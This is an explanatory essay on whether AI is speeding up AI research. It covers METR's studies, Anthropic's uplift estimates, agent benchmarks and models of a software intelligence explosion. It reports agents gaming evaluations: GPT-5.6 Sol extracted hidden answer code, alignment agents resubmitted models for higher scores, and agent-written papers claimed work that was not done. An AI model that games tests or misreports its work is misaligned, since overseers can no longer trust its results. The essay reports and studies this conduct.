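METR's best-known evidence that self-reports are unreliable is a randomized trial from the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in mature software projects they had known for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

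On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these developers would have taken about 119 minutes with it and believed they had taken 80. They believed their uplift was 1.25 when it was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's fourfold uplift were overestimated by the same factor, the true figure would be about 2.7. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the error stays the same as the tools improve. Experts did no better than the developers. Economists had predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and machine-learning specialists had predicted 38%.

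METR also had an AI agent attempt a small set of the real tasks from the trial. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review (METR, 2025). A developer who sees all the tests pass may think the job is nearly done when the slowest part, making the code fit to merge, has barely begun.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and METR called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. METR (2026) has since collected newer data on software developers. The low uplift of 1.2 in the previous section also came from METR, which considers it biased downwards. A trial can understate the benefit if developers who depend on AI refuse to take part, or withhold tasks they would hate to do without it. The finding that people misjudge their own speed may hold for longer than the slowdown, because better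 AI tools don't make it easier to imagine working without them.

More recent studies have found that developers produce much more with AI. He and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and found 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for others to accept. This increase makes a general slowdown from current tools implausible. It is only about half the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, although the comparison is loose because pull requests differ in size and importance.

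Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured software releases and downloads as well as coding activity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. Most of the extra activity therefore didn't show up in releases or downloads, though some of it may have improved existing programs in ways that neither measure captures. Even so, estimating the increase in finished software from the increase in code would have given a figure that was far too high.

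### From code to research

Research follows a similar chain. Code makes experiments possible, experiments produce findings, and a few of the findings make the next model better. Writing more code leads to better models only if the stages in between can keep up.

If code could be written instantly, the researcher in the ten-day experiment could finish about 1.7 times as many experiments, and she would produce about 1.7 times as much code if each experiment needed as much as before. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much. If their work is at all like hers, they cannot have run eight times as many of the same experiments. Either each experiment contained nearly five times as much code, or much of the code served some other purpose.

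A count of lines doesn't measure how useful the extra code is. The code could be very useful if it runs additional checks, catches errors or tries twenty mixtures of training text instead of two. It could also be long-winded, or support experiments that nobody would have thought worthwhile when programming took more effort.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for research. He assumed that the code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and applied several standard economic models of how code combines with other work. All implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He notes that colleagues at METR disagree and that only Claude checked the mathematics.

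A simplified calculation shows how the models can differ and still all give "more than double". Suppose research output depends equally on coding and on all other work, and people do eight times as much coding but the same amount of other work. If code can fully replace other work, output is the average of 8 and 1, or 4.5 times its original level. If code can only partly replace other work, a common formula takes the square root of 8 times 1, which gives about 2.8. If code is useless without a matching amount of other work, output would not change, but then people would have no reason to write so much code.

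That last step is the weakest part of the argument. A reader of Kwa's note described a team that uses easily written code to test more product ideas but finds good ones only about as often as before. The team has a reason to write the code, because each test takes so little effort, but its output hardly grows. When something becomes very easy to do, people also do it for very little benefit. Kwa's conclusion is reasonable if the additional code is as valuable as his assumption requires, but that is the main point in dispute.

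People can also be the bottleneck. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Claude sessions "amount to around 80% idly waiting for human input". Faster AI would not shorten that wait, but letting Claude continue without approval could. This would raise the company's speed and its score on the automation index, but would also reduce human checking.

### Whether progress has doubled

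These figures all measure steps that come before any change in how fast models improve. Anthropic has set a threshold for that pace, which it will reach when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens within its AI development, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

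In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but estimated it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

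The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, again found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. This is the company's own strongest evidence against taking its staff's uplift figures literally. The card still estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 raised the estimate to about 1.7, and it had reached 1.9 by METR's report of 5 November, mainly because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

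The estimate of 1.9 comes from scores on Anthropic's internal index and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the company appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two years.

This estimate depends heavily on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. A few points at the end of a trend line can change its slope considerably, so the next several models will be a useful test. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

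The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not produce it. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but according to Rodriguez they cannot explain why it has lasted. The researchers at Anthropic told METR that they used AI mostly as an assistant, so AI contributed mainly by helping them, not by fully automating their work.

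METR's figures can be reconciled with the Opus 5.5 card's finding that AI has not by itself doubled the pace of progress. If progress is now twice as fast, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. But the plausible range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say with confidence whether AI alone has doubled the company's pace.

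METR and Anthropic disagree about how to treat that uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that from her reading the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed". When an estimate is 1.97 and the errors are this large, "about two" describes it better than "less than two", particularly if the threshold is meant to give an early warning.

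### What outsiders can check

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

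Anthropic and METR both have interests in the matter. Anthropic was preparing to go public when the report appeared, and investors may like to hear that its AI speeds up its own development. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw some marketing and many sincere beliefs in the company's June account. But a figure above two would trigger the company's own safety commitments, which gives it a reason to prefer a lower one. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models.

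In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). McCandlish also promised a report with the company's own analysis of its pace. The added access should make METR's judgement better informed, but other researchers will still have to take that judgement on trust if Anthropic withholds the underlying data.

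Cunningham and colleagues list measurements they think companies could publish without revealing much. Companies could report how quickly their training methods become more efficient, and how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments, and AI systems that do research. They could also report what share of their technical advances AI produced. For example, if a new model reasons better because its training text contained more mathematics, the company would record whether a person or an AI system had the idea to add it, and which of them wrote the code.

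## Outside tests of AI agents on machine-learning research

Researchers can also give an AI agent a research task and grade the result, instead of relying on employees' impressions of their own speed. An agent in these tests is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets it run programs, save files and keep working for hours or days. Agents now do well on many engineering tasks that are scored automatically, but they have mostly failed on open research questions, where an expert has to judge the answer.

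### Engineering tasks with a score

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that OpenAI made from 75 of Kaggle's machine-learning competitions. The agent receives the problem and the data, and has 24 hours to prepare the data, train a model and hand in its predictions. According to *AutoMLGen* (2025), each competition comes with a new split between training and test data, so a program can grade the predictions without Kaggle. The agent earns a bronze, silver or gold medal, or none, depending on how its result compares with those of the human competitors.

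When the benchmark launched in October 2024, the best combination was OpenAI's o1-preview with a scaffold called AIDE, which earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. That model is now several generations old, so the figure is only of historical interest. Even a recent score would partly reflect the scaffold. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) found that the same model's performance on such tasks can vary greatly with the scaffold.

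RE-Bench has only seven tasks, but they are closer to work inside an AI laboratory. In each one, the agent must reduce either a model's loss (a measure of its errors) or the time a program takes to run. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) notes that evaluators need a reference solution to interpret these scores, whereas MLE-bench uses Kaggle's leaderboards. Human experts have also attempted the RE-Bench tasks under time limits, so researchers can compare agents with people directly.

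*PaperBench* (2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce published AI research from scratch. The benchmark's developers worked with the papers' authors to break each paper into a tree of requirements, with small pass-or-fail items at the ends of the branches. A language model grades these items, and the score is their weighted average. Suppose a paper has two main experiments, and the first counts twice as much as the second. An agent that meets three-quarters of the requirements for the first and none for the second scores 50%.

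A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only whether the code looks correct. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains that nobody has to run the code or check its results. A high score here is weaker evidence because code can look right and still fail to reproduce the finding.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models with freely available scaffolds now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago. But when an agent reproduces a study, someone else has already had the idea and shown that it works. In the experiment with the mathematics-heavy training text, an agent with this skill could rebuild the researcher's study from her write-up, though it might not have suspected that more mathematics would help.

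### How METR computes a time horizon

METR uses one scale, the time horizon, to measure how AI models perform on tasks of very different lengths. METR times people on each task, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. Task length means human working time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may need much less than 12 hours to do the work.

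A simple curve of this kind is *p* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the time a person needs and *h* the 50% horizon. With a horizon of 12 hours, the model would succeed on half of the 12-hour tasks, 80% of the three-hour tasks and 20% of the 48-hour tasks. METR's fitted curves can be steeper or flatter. The 80% horizon, here three hours, is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so two headlines can correctly report very different horizons for the same model.

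The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites results showing that GPT-3.5 could do programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. The figure rose to four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

The interval is wide because METR can locate the 50% point only if the model fails enough of the harder tasks. If it solves nearly everything, the data show that its horizon is long but not how long. The January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people at least eight hours, METR (2026) reports. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so one extra success among these raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR therefore considers values above 16 hours unreliable,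 and an apparent acceleration in that range may be due to chance.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
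|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because METR had not watched the model try to run a research programme. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. The judgement covers one model in June and does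 not necessarily apply to OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

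### Two unpublished papers

In mid-2026, Kirgis and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, gave agents a harder kind of problem, using research questions from two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public. An agent could not look up the findings or recall them from its training, and the original authors, who had spent months on the same question, could grade its paper. The team calls this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent works alongside a study it cannot see.

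One question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when new data make such a model much less accurate, but not when the change in the data is harmless.

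Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for graphics chips, its own computer and access to the web. The original authors helped set budgets that should have been large enough for real progress, and wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The six days include a 24-hour extension, which the team granted after the agents had finished their drafts and rated them below the standard for acceptance. The team also asked for a rewrite because the first versions were almost impossible to follow.

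The authors rejected both papers. On the conference's scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. One reviewer called the experiments and methods in the personality paper "bizarre, and hard to understand". The TabPFN agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. The paper's reviewer described this conclusion as a huge and unscientific leap.

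The agents did much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Before the tests, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about errors had expected the agents to get stuck on ones they couldn't fix. The original authors also found the agents' early hypotheses sensible and similar to their own first ideas, and they found a few minor results interesting. The agents ran into trouble when their ideas did not work at once.

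The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, using small, inconclusive experiments. Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis and too quickly rejected one idea after another, which left them with the least interesting one. The TabPFN agent still had more than 100 hours left when it made its failure the paper's main claim.

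The agents had access to good criticism. They could send drafts to another copy of the model, which acted as a conference referee, and to outside AI reviewing tools. The model's own reviews never recommended acceptance, and they mentioned many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, including hand-picked test cases. But these reviews listed the serious faults alongside many trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the one lenient outside tool.

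Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use AI reviews to train better researchers. Their evidence is weak, however, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. Both also exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

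The team repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, in case the first scaffold had held the agents back. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It used most of the money to test hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. Finding a realistic set of shifted data was a clear improvement, but the agent's experiments were again too small, and it produced no new contribution.

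### How far two cases can go

Before the tests, twelve collaborators gave a median probability of 30% to a "weak accept" or better. If agents had a 30% chance each time, they would fail both tests about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%), so two rejections don't rule out that agents sometimes produce an acceptable paper. The scores are stronger evidence than the number of rejections, since one paper received the lowest possible mark and the other the next lowest.

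The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a different way. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team disclosed this and released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public, so other researchers can check at least part of its interpretation. Software faults forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five. The team doubts that the restarts mattered much, because the two papers had similar flaws.

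A more important limitation is that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the strongest models available, and Anthropic had restricted its stronger Fable 5 model on this kind of research. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 15 open problems from physics, chemistry, materials science and related fields. For each problem, a scientist who had written an earlier paper on it proposed an unpublished follow-up study and listed the conditions the study would have to meet.

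None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers or methods that did not match the records. The grading was strict, since failing a single item was enough. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity check. The same model did the grading, but that cannot explain why all 15 failed overall.

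These failures cast some doubt on the idea that agents can carry out research and lack only good ideas. The scientists supplied the direction and stated the conditions openly, but the agents still did not meet the scientists' standard. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating. In their tests, a main agent checked its assistants' work and caught five invented or misreported results, which may partly explain the difference. The two sets of tests also cover different fields, so *Into the Unknown* is only indirect evidence about AI research.

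### Papers that passed peer review

Some AI-written papers have satisfied human reviewers. In 2025, three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist, the system on Field's list of milestones, entered blind review at a workshop of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. That year, the company Intology also reported that the main programme of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the replies to referees.

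These are real successes on open-ended tasks, despite the results of the shadow evaluation. A workshop usually has a lower standard than a main conference, and the researchers who did the original study can find faults that a referee with a few hours would miss. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

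Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Sakana's one acceptance from three submissions is more informative than an announcement of acceptances alone, because the number of submissions is known, but three papers are too few to give a reliable acceptance rate.

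Using AI referees makes the problem worse. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which fabricated papers scored high enough to be accepted, and another in which rewriting only the prose changed the scores. It also cites independent evaluations of complete AI research systems that found failed experiments and incorrect numbers.

AI reviews are most useful when they are unfavourable, because a reviewer trained on similar data to the AI it is reviewing has little obvious reason to be too harsh. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. One AI reviewer gave the papers an average of 5.4 out of 10, and another gave them 4.1. The reviewers mostly judged the papers to be at or near workshop level, and found none clearly good enough for a main conference. The papers scored high for correctness and low for novelty,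 which is roughly what one would expect from agents that work competently but choose safe questions.

### Ten alignment failures

The most favourable evidence comes from a test with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, flattering agreement with users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so the study is less independent than the others in this section.

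Five agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up and trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's methods and scores, and build on what had worked.

The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closes. If a model scores 60 out of 100 before training and 70 afterwards, the method has closed a quarter of the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which falls to zero if the score on any one benchmark fails to improve, so it was hard to win by doing well on only one. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

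The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But in comparisons on flattering agreement, the complete setup closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

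The comparison was very uneven. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Taking the best of so many attempts inflates the score. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved a score by two points, the luckiest would look about five points better than it was. The paper acknowledges this bias and does not treat the result as a direct contest. The result does show that a cheap search can find a better method than an expert's first proposal.

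In a second comparison, the agents began from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well. Human guidance may have added little because all the agents had read the same literature and could abandon the suggested idea after a fair try. Still, the result is evidence against the common view among the interviewed researchers that AI systems need people to supply the ideas, at least when a benchmark can quickly rule out bad ones.

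A smaller experiment came closest to AI helping to build its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. People had chosen the behaviours and built the audit, and the agent could change only the data. The result concerns safer behaviour rather than greater capability, but preparing data and testing the trained model are ordinary parts of AI development.

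### Predicting which idea will work

Running 150 experiments is practical when each takes half an hour on one chip, but when a single run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, a laboratory has to judge beforehand which ideas are worth testing. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested this skill by having a model read descriptions of two research ideas and predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks.

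Ordinary leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. A system built for the task was right 63.6% of the time. If a laboratory had 100 pairs of ideas and could test only one from each, this system would choose the better idea about 64 times, compared with 50 by tossing a coin. That could save a lot of money on expensive experiments, but it is far from reliable judgement. (Anthropic's similar figure of 64% counted how often Claude's decisions compared favourably with people's, so the two are not equivalent.)

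*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained much smaller models to make the same kind of prediction, using a dataset of 11,488 pairs of ideas. In both studies, someone had already written the ideas and chosen the benchmarks, so neither study could test whether a model would recognize a good idea that has no benchmark yet, or notice that both ideas in a pair were not worth pursuing.

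### Why a clear score helps agents

An automatic score makes it useful to try many methods. Suppose each method an agent proposes has a 2% chance of being a real improvement. In 150 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. But if the agent couldn't tell which attempts had succeeded and had to pick one at random, its chance of picking a real improvement would still be 2%. In the alignment study, benchmark scores determined the choice. The agents in the shadow evaluation had to judge for themselves whether a weak result meant a bad idea or a bad experiment, and they were often wrong.

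Training probably adds to this advantage. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The method works best when a program can check success immediately, according to Newsroom America, and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction. Agents have therefore had the most practice on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

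A score can also mislead. The alignment team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases where an agent resubmitted the same model for another chance at a higher score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more serious danger in research that is hard to supervise, where results may look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. This is less likely on a well-built benchmark, where a bad method usually gets a bad score.

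AI agents do not always make large gains, even when the score is perfectly clear. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated human work costs roughly $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real gains. At METR's estimated rate, which is very uncertain, $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4%.

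The agents probably did better in the alignment study because the small models they trained still had many easy faults to fix. In the speedrun, they started from a version that people had already improved dozens of times. The leading AI companies face both situations. A new training method may still have plenty of easy improvements left, but engineers have been improving the main training code for years.

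The tests also measure different things that people mean by automated AI research.

| Test | What people supplied | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench and RE-Bench | The problem and the score | AI assistance with engineering |
| PaperBench | A finished study to reproduce | AI assistance with coding and experiments |
| Time horizon | A defined task and a way to check it | How long a task people can hand over |
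| Ten alignment failures | The goal, the benchmarks and the rules | Automation of projects with a measurable goal |
| Predicting outcomes | Two ideas and the benchmarks | Choosing between experiments |
| Shadow evaluation | The question and the budget | Full automation, except for choosing the question |

High scores in the upper rows are good evidence that AI can do much of the work under people's direction, but poor evidence of full automation. The most relevant test of full automation is the shadow evaluation, which agents failed. None of the tests measured whether AI speeds up progress across the whole field.

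Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If most progress comes from improving well-defined scores, agents could contribute a great deal even if they couldn't write a good NeurIPS paper. Someone would still have to decide what to measure and build a test that agents can't pass with a trick. METR has tried having AI models do this work by designing new evaluations of AI systems, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to its November 2026 update.

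## Whether automating research would speed up AI progress

Agents that can build, run and repair experiments could take over much of a laboratory's work. How much faster the laboratory's models would improve depends on the work still left to people and on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Specialists have not settled this question. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research.

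### The work that stays slow

Amdahl's law, which limited the researcher's gain in the ten-day experiment, has an exact form. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose AI does 80% of the research work ten times as fast as people did, and the other 20% takes as long as before. The 80% shrinks to 8%, so the whole job takes 28% of its former time and goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20% would limit the speed-up to a factor of five.

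The share *s* is measured in the time people used to spend on the work. If an AI system wrote all of the code in the ten-day experiment, *s* would be only 0.4, because programming took four of the ten days. A company whose AI writes 90% of its code may therefore have an *s* far below 0.9.

Even if AI worked instantly, research could go at most 5 times as fast when AI does 80% of the work, 10 times at 90%, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. The limit doubles each time AI takes over half of the remaining work. So two people who agree that AI will soon do "most" of the research can expect very different speeds.

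The formula assumes that the laboratory keeps doing the same mix of work. In practice it would do more of the work that AI had made faster, and might get more out of AI than the formula allows. The formula also gives a single speed-up, without compounding. Woodhouse argues in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that if Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But the doubling could be a single speed-up that doesn't compound.

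### From one speed-up to a loop

Chan and 21 co-authors consider what would happen after AI research is fully automated. The co-authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Once AI systems do all the research, better software enlarges the research workforce. If an improvement lets a model run on half as many chips, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers.

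That workforce could be very large from the start. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). An AI agent produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. OpenAI's capacity is therefore equivalent to about 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than present models, and that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research.

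A growing workforce speeds up progress only if it grows faster than the work gets harder. The "returns to research effort", *r*, compare these two rates. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain that *r* is 1 if doubling the research input doubles the quality of the software, and 2 if doubling the input quadruples the quality.

To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose that twice as many researchers do twice as much work, and that each doubling of software quality doubles the automated workforce. If the next doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the larger workforce finishes it in the same time, so *r* is 1 and progress continues at a constant rate. If the next doubling takes four times as much work, *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and progress slows. If it takes 1.4 times as much work, *r* is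 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long, and progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Eventually *r* must fall below 1, because computers have physical limits.

A simple equation shows how fast progress could accelerate. The level of the software, *A*, starts at 1 on the day of full automation and grows at a yearly rate of *g*·*A*^φ, where *g* is the rate on the first day and φ (phi) describes how strongly the rate responds to better software. The value of φ is positive when *r* is above 1, zero when *r* is 1, and negative when *r* is below 1.

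Under this equation, *A*^(−φ) falls in a straight line from 1, by φ·*g* each year. The pace reaches ten times its original value when *A*^(−φ) reaches 0.1, which takes 0.9/(φ·*g*) years. With φ = 0.5 and *g* = 1.1 a year (a rate that would triple the quality of the software in a year if it stayed constant), that is 0.9/0.55, or about 1.6 years. By then the software is 100 times as good as it was at the start.

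About two months later, the equation gives infinitely good software. That is impossible, so something the equation leaves out must eventually slow the process down.

Chan and colleagues calculate that the same tenfold acceleration would take about 1.5 years. They assume a weaker response (φ = 0.39) but a faster start, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the pace passes ten times its starting value within nine doublings, or 17 months. Progress that now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

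The result is sensitive to *r*. In the model, *r* is λ/β and φ is λ − β, where λ measures the gain from adding researchers and β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, which is close to the model's value, φ is *r* − 1.

| *r* | Years to a tenfold pace, if *g* = 1.1 | Years to a tenfold pace, if *g* = 1.85 (a first doubling of about 4.5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Never | Never |
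| 1.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, so even people who accept the model could expect AI progress to become ten times as fast after half a year or after four years, depending on which estimate they use.

The calculation also assumes that *r* stays constant and that neither compute nor data runs short. It starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of artificial researchers. Such a jump would make the acceleration arrive sooner.

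The equation also overstates how much AI progress would accelerate, because it describes only software. AI improves partly because companies use more computing power. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, assumes that software and computing power each account for half of recent progress. If so, software improving ten times as fast, while computing power kept growing as before, would make overall AI progress 5.5 times as fast. A year's progress would then take nine or ten weeks, rather than the five it would take if all progress were ten times as fast.

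### Where the estimates of r come from

In most fields that economists have studied, including computer chips, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required more and more researchers. Ho and Whitfill tried to measure how quickly this happens in three areas of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers to represent research effort, and compared it with how efficiently the software used computing power.

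All three central estimates of *r* were above 1, and the highest was for language models, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% credible interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

The number of papers is also a poor measure of research effort. Language models use "residual connections", a design that draws heavily on computer vision research, but a count of papers on language leaves that research out. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for software quality, so they had to assume steady progress. Economists developed the underlying model for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year. It may fail when the workforce grows a thousandfold, because some discoveries have to come one after another, however many researchers are available.

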